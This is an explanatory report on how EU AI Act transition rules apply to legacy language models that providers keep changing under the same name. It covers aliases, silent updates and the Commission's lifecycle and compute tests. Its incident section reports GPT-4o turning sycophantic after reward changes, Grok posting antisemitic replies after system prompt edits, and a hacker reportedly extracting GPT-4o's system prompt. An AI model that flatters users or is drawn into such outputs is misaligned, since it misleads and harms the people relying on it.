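# Legacy AI models, continuous updates and transition rules

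## Model updates and transition rules: the background

A law that sets new duties for AI products has to name a date on which they begin, and by then many products are already on the market. A model released before that date is a legacy model. Lawmakers usually give providers of these older products extra time to comply, or exempt a product until its provider changes it. Such a provision is called a transition rule, and the practice is also known as grandfathering. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains several transition rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote some of them in July 2026.

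Transition rules come from fields where products mostly stay the same after they leave the factory, whereas a language model that people use through a website keeps changing. The provider (the firm that develops the model and offers it under its own name) runs it on computers it controls, so it can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or replace it overnight without changing the name users see. Whether the model offered in December 2026 still gets the extra time to comply that its 2025 version had depends on what the provider changed and how the law treats those changes.

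### The parts of a hosted model

Users see one model, but the provider runs a stack of parts and can change most of them separately. The core part is the weights, which are numbers that each set the strength of one connection between nodes in a neural network. The network passes data through layers of these connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that, in training, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths when the model makes mistakes. The weights are the model in the narrow sense, because anyone who has the file of weights and the code to run it has the model.

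Pre-training is the long initial run in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large dataset and picks up its general abilities. Post-training is all later training of the same weights. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples, reinforcement learning (which scores the model's answers and shifts the weights toward the high-scoring ones) and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Earlier gains in capability came largely from larger models and larger pre-training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A provider can now make a model noticeably more capable without pre-training a new one, which is a problem for any rule based only on pre-training.

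The remaining parts are outside the weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider or an application adds before the user's text, covering matters such as tone, available tools and topics to avoid. Rewriting it takes minutes and requires no training, but it can change the model's answers considerably.

Safety filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that check a request before it reaches the main model or an answer before it reaches the user. In a passage on sexual deepfakes, the European Union lists filters alongside safeguards that apply at other stages. Data cleaning happens before training, and refusal training alters the weights. Prompt guardrails and content filters run beside the model, so a provider can make a service safer or less safe without changing the weights. Developers combine these measures so that if one fails, others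 at a different stage limit the damage. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

Some services also use a router, which chooses which of several models answers each request. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a public log of changes to its developer interface, describes three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol for frontier capability, Terra for a balance of ability and cost, and Luna for high-volume work. A router could send a spelling question to the cheapest version and a mathematical proof to the strongest. Moving the threshold between them would change which model a given user gets, even though the models themselves had not changed.

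A model's answers also depend on its serving settings, which control how computers run the weights. One setting is numerical precision, the number of digits stored for each weight. Storing fewer digits saves memory and time but requires rounding, so 0.7431 might become 0.74. Across billions of weights, these small errors can add up and change which word the model chooses when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Another setting is the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI set the default to "medium" when it released GPT-5.5 to developers in April 2026, and a different default would have produced somewhat different answers from the same weights.

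### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

Developers can request a model by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of the weights, usually identified by a date or version number. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. In 2023 developers could ask OpenAI for "gpt-4-0314", a snapshot, or for "gpt-4", an alias that pointed to the latest version. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it offers both because a new version improves on most measures but may get worse at some tasks, so developers may prefer to keep using the old one.

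Suppose a small firm builds a travel-advice app in July 2026 that calls OpenAI's alias "chat-latest". On 6 August, OpenAI points that alias to a new snapshot, as it actually did on that date and on 24 June. The app's customers now get answers from a different model, even though the firm hasn't changed its code. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol rather than "chat-latest" for production use, and a developer who follows the changelog would know about the update. But for the app's customers it is a silent update, a change to a served model that users are not told about when it happens.

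An alias may lag behind the newest snapshot, which was the subject of the forum thread. The writer presumed that OpenAI waits on purpose so that early adopters can find the faults first. A snapshot name fixes only the weights, so the software that runs the model can still change. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster by changing that software, and said the weights were unchanged.

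### Why lawmakers spare older products

The arguments for transition rules are much older than AI and have been tested hardest in environmental law. In *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, Huber (2011) surveyed American rules on pollution and natural resources and found that the same few arguments recurred.

One argument for protecting existing firms from new rules is fairness. A firm that built its factory to the standards of the day relied on the law, and changing the rules afterwards seems unjust. Huber is not much persuaded. Applied consistently, the argument would forbid any change in the law, and nobody can say where reliance begins, since a firm that had finished planning a factory could claim protection too. Protecting reliance also rewards firms that do the legal minimum over firms that prepare for stricter rules they can see coming. A variant of the argument concerns investments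 that lose value when the rules change. It succeeds more often in legislatures than in American courts, which rarely award compensation on that ground.

The cost of retrofitting is the stronger argument, at least for some duties. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, starts from a factory with a five-year-old smoke scrubber when a cheaper and cleaner type comes out. A new factory should install the new type. The old factory would have to buy a second scrubber and refit the building around it, and society would gain only the difference in smoke between the two devices. In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution costs $1,000 and lowers the risk of a $500,000 harm from 10 to 8 percent, which saves $10,000 in expected harm. The example can be extended to include a newer device at the same price that lowers the risk to 7.9 percent. A firm with neither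 device should buy the newer one, because it gets $10,500 of safety for $1,000. A firm that already owns the older one would pay another $1,000 for only $500 of additional safety. The reasoning also applies to firms that started when there was no rule, as most AI providers did.

Shavell limits the argument to durable precautions, which keep working in later years without being paid for again. It doesn't cover how often a firm inspects a tank of toxic waste for leaks, because next year's inspections cost the same whatever the firm did this year. The law can therefore raise the required frequency for everyone at once. Applied to AI, this distinction favors some requests for extra time over others. A provider may find it very hard to reconstruct, years later, what went into a training dataset. A system prompt or a filter is closer to the tank inspection because the provider rewrites it regularly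 anyway, so its age is a poor reason to exempt it.

Transition rules also serve a practical purpose, because no firm can comply immediately. The European Union gave providers of older generative systems four extra months to start marking their output as artificial, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". It postponed the duties on high-risk systems (AI used for listed sensitive purposes such as hiring, or as a safety component of a regulated product) because the authorities themselves were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. By October 2026, one of these standards had appeared. Unlike a transition rule, which helps only older products, a postponement also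 helps new ones.

Exempting older products from new rules also risks defeating the law's purpose. The exemption gives them a cost advantage over new products, so their owners keep them in use longer. Huber cites one study in which pollution rose by 27 percent in states with such exemptions relative to states without them, and another which found that regulation made power-plant equipment older but still cut total emissions. The size of the damage is therefore open to dispute, though the incentive to keep older products is not. Both Huber and Shavell suspect that the political influence of established firms explains much of the existing grandfathering.

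### Three kinds of transition rule

Transition rules differ mainly in what brings the relief to an end.

A later deadline ends the relief on a fixed date. American law gave the owners of existing underground storage tanks until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them, with fines of up to $11,000 a day for tanks that kept operating without the upgrade. Deadlines leave little room for argument about when the relief stops, though firms may lobby for late ones, and a regulator that postpones one makes the next less credible. The AI Act sets a deadline of this kind for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Article 111, those on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

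Some transition rules exempt an existing product until its owner alters it. American coal plants are the notorious example. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict limits for new plants and applied them to existing plants only if they underwent "modification". Lawmakers expected many of the old plants to close soon, but as Huber recounts, the owners kept them running for decades longer while lawyers fought over which repairs counted as a modification. This kind of exemption is inherently weak because the firm that benefits from it also decides whether to make the changes that would end it. The AI Act gives existing high-risk systems the same kind of exemption, bringing them under the Act only after significant changes in their design.

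Under a permanent exemption, the owner of an old lawnmower can run it for as long as it works, however much cleaner new ones have to be. *Article 111* contains no exemption that is permanent in form, but a high-risk system could stay exempt indefinitely if a private firm never significantly redesigns it. An exemption that lasts until a system changes can therefore become permanent in practice. The Act prevents this for systems intended for public authorities by setting a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

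### The main EU dates

Tremolada (2026), in *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?*, reported that the extra time for marking ended on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) reported that a new prohibition on sexual deepfakes took effect the same day.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
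| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules of the Act, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026; ban on AI-made non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance by general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring |
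| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products under EU safety law |

### A fixed status for a changing object

Each of the Act's transition rules gives an individual object extra time if it was on the market before a set date. This works well enough for ordinary goods. If a manufacturer sells a taximeter to a distributor in January and stricter requirements begin on 1 March, a garage may normally still fit it in a taxi later that month, because it is clearly the same taximeter.

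A hosted model has no such object to point to, and its name is a poor guide. "Chat-latest" has referred to several snapshots in turn, while "gpt-5.6" and "gpt-5.6-sol" are two names for one model, since OpenAI sends requests for the first to the second. A change to the weights is also a poor test of whether a model is new. Under that test, a week of minor fine-tuning would end the transition period, but a drastic change to the filters would not. The AI Act adds a complication by imposing some duties for models and others for AI systems, which are the complete products that providers build around models, such as chat services. A new system prompt changes only the system, while post-training changes both the model and the system.

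Whether an update creates a new model, which deadline applies, and what the provider must test are separate questions. Suppose a general-purpose model went on sale in the EU in June 2025 and powers a chat service launched the same day. In November 2026 the provider puts the model through extensive post-training but keeps its name. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether this makes a new model depends on a test that covers the model's whole lifecycle, starting from its large pre-training run. If it is still the same model, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to meet its duties. If it is a new one, the duties apply as soon as the provider places it on the market. The chat service has a separate deadline. If it still counts as the system launched in June 2025, the provider has until 2 December 2026 to start marking its output. Neither deadline determines what the provider must test,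 because the November training may have given the model a dangerous ability that nobody looked for in 2025, and that risk is the same whether or not the model is legally new.

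## What providers change under an unchanged model name

Deciding whether an update made a new model requires a record of which weights, instructions and filters the provider was serving on a given day. The providers' own documentation is the place to start. OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok) all publish rules for naming models, but these rules differ. A name without a date can be a fixed snapshot at one firm and an alias that moves to newer versions at another.

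### How four providers name their models

OpenAI still pairs many aliases with dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5" and "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and when it moves an alias it sometimes records the old target too. On 13 January 2026 it moved "gpt-realtime-mini" to a December snapshot and told developers which October snapshot to request if they needed the previous one. But in its six entries for "chat-latest", the alias that follows ChatGPT, between 5 May and 24 November 2026, OpenAI never identified the snapshot behind the alias. In May "chat-latest" pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and since August it has pointed to the latest model available to paying subscribers.

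According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one fixed snapshot for as long as the ID exists. IDs have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot even though it looks like an alias, such as the earlier "claude-sonnet-4-5". Anthropic promises to keep a model's weights and configuration fixed, but the promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers (a kind of filter) or the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic says an update to these parts is the most likely cause if a model starts to behave differently under the same ID.

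Google uses four kinds of model name. It says stable names "usually don't change". It moves a "latest" name to each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Preview names can carry a date, and Google gives at least two weeks' warning before it retires one. Experimental names come with no promise of stability.

Google has also redirected both dated and stable names to newer models. In April 2025 it released a preview called "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25". From 6 May that name returned a newer version, and by 26 June Google was redirecting it to the stable "gemini-2.5-pro". Since 1 December 2026, requests for "gemini-2.5-pro" have themselves gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices. The original model came out in June 2025, before the EU's cut-off date for legacy general-purpose models, and its replacement came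 out in September 2026, so anyone who dated the model by its name would be wrong by more than a year. On Google Cloud, the company's platform for business customers, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead, so the customer can see that something has changed.

At xAI, a plain model name points to the latest stable version, a name ending in "-latest" points to the newest version, stable or not, and a name with a date always points to the same version. xAI recommends the first two to most users so that they get new features automatically. Google recommends using a specific stable model for most production apps.

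The record should also include retirement dates. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. But it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. Still, providers may retire many legacy models before they have to bring them into compliance. OpenAI plans to end general developer access to o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all released before August 2025, more than six months before the EU deadline for models of that age.

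### Apps, developer interfaces and the pace of releases

A developer's changelog is weak evidence of what people saw in the consumer app. When OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, it gave the model only to eligible paid plans and warned that availability might vary during the rollout, so two people using ChatGPT at the same time could have had different models. The news site 9to5Google noticed that when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025, Google's app did not signal the change.

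By late 2026 a record could go out of date within weeks. OpenAI released seven general-purpose models in its GPT-6 series to developers between 3 September and 17 November. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and had added Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon by 18 November. According to Releasebot, Google will send requests for "gemini-4-argon" to Carbon instead of Argon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release.

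The providers announced these changes. A better test of a record is whether it would have captured the changes that went wrong, several of which users noticed before the provider explained anything.

### New weights: GPT-4o in April 2025

The clearest case of retraining under an unchanged name is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to post-training, where the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

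OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown OpenAI that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with an edited system prompt, and the old weights again.

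Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI withdrew the update after what VentureBeat (2025) described as widespread reports from users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

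OpenAI published a short statement on 29 April and the longer account on 2 May, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future. In the longer account, OpenAI also disclosed that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. The name had therefore covered at least six versions in a year. OpenAI did not publish the system prompt, but Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing it.

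### New instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed quickly because the replies were public, and the problem stopped within hours. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. It promised tighter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic had started publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in 2024.

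The published prompts soon proved somewhat useful, because they let anyone see an edit xAI made on 6 July. The edit added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI deleted the line that day and switched off the bot's replies.

Four days later, however, xAI gave a different cause. It said that an update to code upstream of the bot had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. These told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault. If that account is right, the line that outsiders had found in the public prompt was not the main problem. A record of the system prompt needs to include the full text that the model received, including anything that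 other software added.

### Faults in the serving software: Claude in August and September 2025

A provider can also change a model's answers by accident, even when the weights and instructions stay the same. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults in the systems that ran its models, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025), which summarised the company's account.

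One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another fault, a misconfiguration of servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, also disrupted the selection of likely next words in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

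Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates depending on the hardware. Two customers could request the same model at the same moment and only one would get the degraded version. The variation also made the complaints hard to interpret, because they pointed to no single cause. On 12 September, Anthropic reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and put fixes in place. It closed the incident five days later and published a technical post-mortem.

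### Three product changes at once: Claude Code in 2026

Something similar happened the following spring in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three changes, which this time the company had made on purpose.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept losing its record of why it had done things, until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system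 prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the line four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Here too, users reported the problem. Anthropic's staff at first could not reproduce it in their own use or in their evaluations, and the line about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic had explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product when that change took effect, but it gave a combined account only after the last fix. It reset subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

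Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's interface saw no change, because all three changes were in the product built around the model. "Opus 4.6" therefore behaved differently depending on how a customer accessed it. A record of model IDs alone would show no change to it between 4 March and 20 April.

### What a change record has to contain

Of these incidents, only the GPT-4o update involved new weights, so a log of weights alone would miss the rest. Weights still need their own entry, preferably with a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. In practice, the hash changes if any number in the file changes. With hashes, an auditor could check a provider's claim that a model is unchanged. Outsiders currently have to trust such claims or test statistically whether the answers have shifted. Each copy would need its own hash, because the same snapshot stored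 at lower numerical precision is a different file.

The record should also give the training compute added since the previous snapshot, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Readers can't tell from a date and a name whether an update was a week of light fine-tuning or a huge reinforcement learning run, and the EU's test for a new model depends partly on compute.

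| Field | What to enter | A case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Identifier, and a hash of each served copy of the weights | GPT-4o, whose name covered at least six versions in a year |
| Training compute added | FLOP since the previous snapshot, and the type of training | The post-training behind the April 2025 update |
| System prompt version | Full text as the model received it, with start and end times | Grok in July 2025; Claude Code in April 2026 |
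| Safeguards version | Versions of the filters and classifiers in use | Claude, whose classifiers can change under a fixed ID |
| Serving settings | Default reasoning effort, routing rules, hardware, precision | Claude in August 2025; Claude Code in March 2026 |
| Aliases | Every name that led to the snapshot, with dates | "gemini-2.5-pro" since 1 December 2026 |
| Market availability | First and last day in each market, separately for app and developer interface | GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only some ChatGPT users |

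An outsider can fill in part of this table. xAI's *Inference API* lists each model's aliases and creation time. OpenAI's equivalent list can include a shutdown date but does not show which snapshot an alias points to, as a developer complained in the forum thread *More detailed information about models*. A firm that builds on these models can date many changes itself by saving such lists every day, along with the models' answers to a fixed set of questions. It has to ask the provider for the hashes, the added compute and the safeguard versions.

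## When an updated general-purpose model is a new model under EU law

Whether an updated model keeps its extra time to comply depends on the deadline in Article 111(3) of the AI Act and on the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which explain what the Commission regards as one model. It also depends on who made the update. If another firm does training that would not have changed the original provider's deadline, that firm can still become the provider of a new model, with duties that start at once.

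### The deadline in Article 111(3)

Paragraph 3 of *Article 111* requires providers of general-purpose AI models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 to take "the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. It doesn't mention updates, whereas paragraph 2 ends the exemption for high-risk systems once their design changes significantly. Lawmakers therefore knew how to make a transition period depend on changes to the product, but did not do so for models. They also left paragraph 3 unchanged in July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced paragraph 2 and added a paragraph on the marking of AI output.

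But an update that creates a new model leaves that model without a transition period. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a note the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote before the rules began, covers the easy cases. If the original and the modified version both came out before 2 August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply. If both came out later, neither has extra time. The case is harder when the original came out before that date and the modified version after it, as is now true of most legacy models still under development.

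Whether a model is a legacy model depends on the first day it was available in the EU in any form. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes release as a chatbot, mobile app, developer interface, cloud service or download, whether free or paid. Releases outside the EU do not count. A model that went on sale in the United States in July 2025 and in the EU that September is not a legacy model, unless another firm had already built it into a product sold in the EU.

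### One pre-training run, one model

The Act does not specify how much a model can change before it becomes another model. In paragraph 23 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that the boundaries of a model are hard to draw, because providers develop models through techniques such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) and merging the weights of several models. It therefore interprets the word "model" broadly.

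A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, which a footnote defines as the "foundational training run conducted on a large amount of data" to build general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before this don't start the lifecycle. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, whether before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models".

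Under this test, neither the size of an update nor the model's name matters. A legacy model is still the same model after a year of reinforcement learning, even if its provider sells it under a new version number. It would be a new model if the provider replaced its weights with those from a new pre-training run, even under the old name. A change record therefore also needs a field for the pre-training run each snapshot descends from, including the run's start date and compute.

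Lawyers differ a little on how firm the test is. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that later work by the original provider is "never a new model". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, is more cautious and advises both providers and other firms to consider whether a significant change has produced a new model.

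The European Commission had not revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) by the start of May 2026, when the download page still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. It has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience, court rulings or market changes, so the page is worth checking before relying on paragraph 23.

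### The one-third test for other firms

The lifecycle test protects only the original provider. A downstream modifier, a different firm that changes the model, becomes the provider of the modified version if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These things are hard to judge directly, so the European Commission uses compute as an indicator:

**compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model**

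Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The threshold is then one third of that, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP has used one twelfth of the original compute, so it does not become a provider.

Many developers keep their training compute secret. A modifier that cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it uses a substitute.

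| What the modifier knows | Threshold for its modification |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that figure |
| Only that the model has systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (one third of 10^25) |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (one third of 10^23) |

If the firm in the example could not find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it would become a provider after all, because the 5 × 10^23 FLOP it used is 15 times the substitute threshold for a model without systemic risk. The substitute thresholds are based on roughly the lowest compute at which a model enters its class, so missing information nearly always counts against the modifier. The modifier should therefore ask the original developer for the figure or estimate it from the model's size and training data. The Commission accepts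 estimates that the firm believes are accurate to within 30 percent.

The rules on what to count are especially important for reinforcement learning. For a model with systemic risk, the count includes the compute spent on generating private synthetic training data, even data that the developer throws away. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, the compute spent on generating answers during reinforcement learning should count. Compute spent on safety evaluations, failed experiments and training separate reward models does not count. For a model without systemic risk, the count includes only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, so the same training run can produce a smaller figure.

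A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification. It must document what it changed, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the related safety duties. The modifier also does not appear to inherit the original's transition period. According to Clifford Chance's August 2025 analysis, *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes a legacy model after 2 August 2025, at least for the modified version.

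It isn't always obvious who the modifier is. A bank might upload examples to a provider's fine-tuning service and use the customised model without it ever leaving the provider's servers. The European Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The original provider controls the weights in this example, so it would more likely count as the modifier.

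The test's bigger weakness is that compute is only a rough guide to how much a model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities, using modest datasets and far less than one third of the original compute. Because the threshold is only indicative, such a change could still make the institution a provider. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold in 2025 and described the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

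### The threshold that original providers escaped

The Commission consulted the public on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025. According to Clifford Chance, in the working documents that preceded the final text, an update by the original provider also created a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original compute. The final version applies this threshold only to downstream modifiers.

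One of the European Commission's reasons for the threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. The original provider can test its own updates, but it cannot reasonably foresee how someone else's large modification will change the systemic risk. The other reasons apply whoever makes the change. A change of that size may matter to regulators and to firms that build on the model, and it probably involved a lot of new data, which copyright holders may want to know about.

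The omission does the public little harm when a model already has to comply, because its provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and, if the model has systemic risk, must assess that risk continuously. It matters much more for legacy models, whose providers don't have those duties yet.

### The argument for continued legacy status

Clifford Chance wrote that the final guidelines "lend weight" to the argument that a legacy model remains a legacy model, with a deadline of 2 August 2027, even if the provider modifies it after 2 August 2025. The reasoning is that everything the provider does after the large pre-training run belongs to the same model. The firm made an exception for a new large pre-training run and recommended weighing all the available guidance.

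Paragraph 109 of the guidelines supports the conclusion more directly. In that paragraph, the European Commission quotes Article 111(3) and adds that the provision covers legacy models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Read with paragraph 23, this leaves little doubt about the Commission's position. A provider that has only post-trained a legacy model, however heavily, can expect the Commission to accept the 2027 deadline.

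It is less certain that a court would agree. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A claimant who wanted a stricter reading could cite recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which mentions that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models" and does not limit this to outside firms. They could also cite the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes that aim to modify its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission's guidelines refer to both passages, but only when discussing downstream modifiers. Neither passage would decide the case alone, because a recital imposes no duties and the Blue Guide is only guidance. A provider that had followed the Commission's published reading would also have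 a good defence against a fine.

The Act's purpose is a better reason for doubt. The Commission took the idea of a lifecycle from recitals under which providers of models with systemic risk should assess and reduce the risks throughout a model's life. A broad notion of "model" serves that aim because the provider's duties then continue through every update. Providers of legacy models have no such duties before August 2027, so for those models the same broad notion prolongs an exemption.

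Shavell's argument about the cost of retrofitting doesn't help much either, because a provider that collects post-training data in November 2026 can document the data while collecting it.

### When post-training rivals pre-training

The growth of reinforcement learning also makes the test harder to apply. The Commission's footnote describes what follows the large pre-training run as fine-tuning for specialisation or other "post-training enhancements", which suggests that the model already has its general abilities by then. But the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that post-training is a growing source of new capabilities.

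Suppose a legacy model was originally trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and in 2026 its provider adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, or 37.5 percent of the original compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the result is still the old model. If an outside firm had done the same training, it would have become the provider of a new model, because the Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. There is no reason to expect a smaller change when the original provider does the training, and that provider may well know better than an outside firm how to use the compute.

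The total in this example is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which also puts the model above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Read literally, Article 111(3) would let the provider delay the extra safety duties until August 2027 too. The argument for continued legacy status is probably most open to challenge here, because the provider would be delaying risk assessments of a model that has only just become powerful enough to need them. A careful provider would notify the Commission anyway. Under the guidelines, providers below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute throughout the lifecycle, and the normal time limit for notification is two weeks.

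The transition period has a fixed end date, just under eight months away as of early December 2026. After that, whether an update by the same provider counts as a new model will matter far less.

### Continued pre-training, old weights, distillation and merging

Some kinds of update are hard to place even if one accepts the guidelines completely.

In continued pre-training, the provider trains an existing model further on a large body of new text, often to update its knowledge. This is later development of the same model, so paragraph 23 seems to cover it. But a long enough run on enough data also fits the footnote's definition of a large pre-training run, which would start a new lifecycle. The Commission doesn't give a number for "large". A provider can safely treat a run as an update if it uses only a few percent as much data as the original, but not if it is on the scale of the original.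 The abandoned one-third threshold would be a sensible point to stop relying on legacy status, although the guidelines don't require it.

A provider can also copy old weights into a new network, sometimes a larger one, and use them instead of random numbers as the starting point for a full pre-training run. The better view is that this produces a new model, because a model's lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run and this one has had its own. The European Commission expects the provider to include the compute behind the old weights in the new model's cumulative compute, but that is only a rule for measuring compute and doesn't make the two a single model.

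It is less clear whether a distilled model counts as a new model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and providers sell many students as cheap versions of a flagship. The Commission lists distillation as a technique that a provider may use to develop a model, which suggests that a student could share its teacher's lifecycle. The compute rules don't resolve the question, because providers may leave out the compute spent on the teacher whether or not teacher and student are the same model. The Commission evidently thinks that either is possible.

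Whether a distilled "student" model is new should depend largely on how the provider made it. If the provider trained it from scratch on a huge dataset that included the teacher model's outputs, it had its own foundational training run and is a new model. If the provider removed parts of the teacher and used a short round of distillation to recover the lost performance, the student is a later stage of the same model. For students between these extremes that first reached the EU market after August 2025, providers have a weak claim to the 2027 deadline.

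Merging is usually simpler. Providers average the weights of several versions of a model to combine their strengths, which tends to work only when the versions come from the same pre-training run. The merged model then belongs to the lifecycle those versions share. If a provider did manage to merge a legacy model with one it pre-trained in 2026, the guidelines call for adding up the compute of both but don't specify which date to use. The later date is safer, because otherwise mixing in a small share of old weights could exempt a new model.

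### What legacy models need by August 2027

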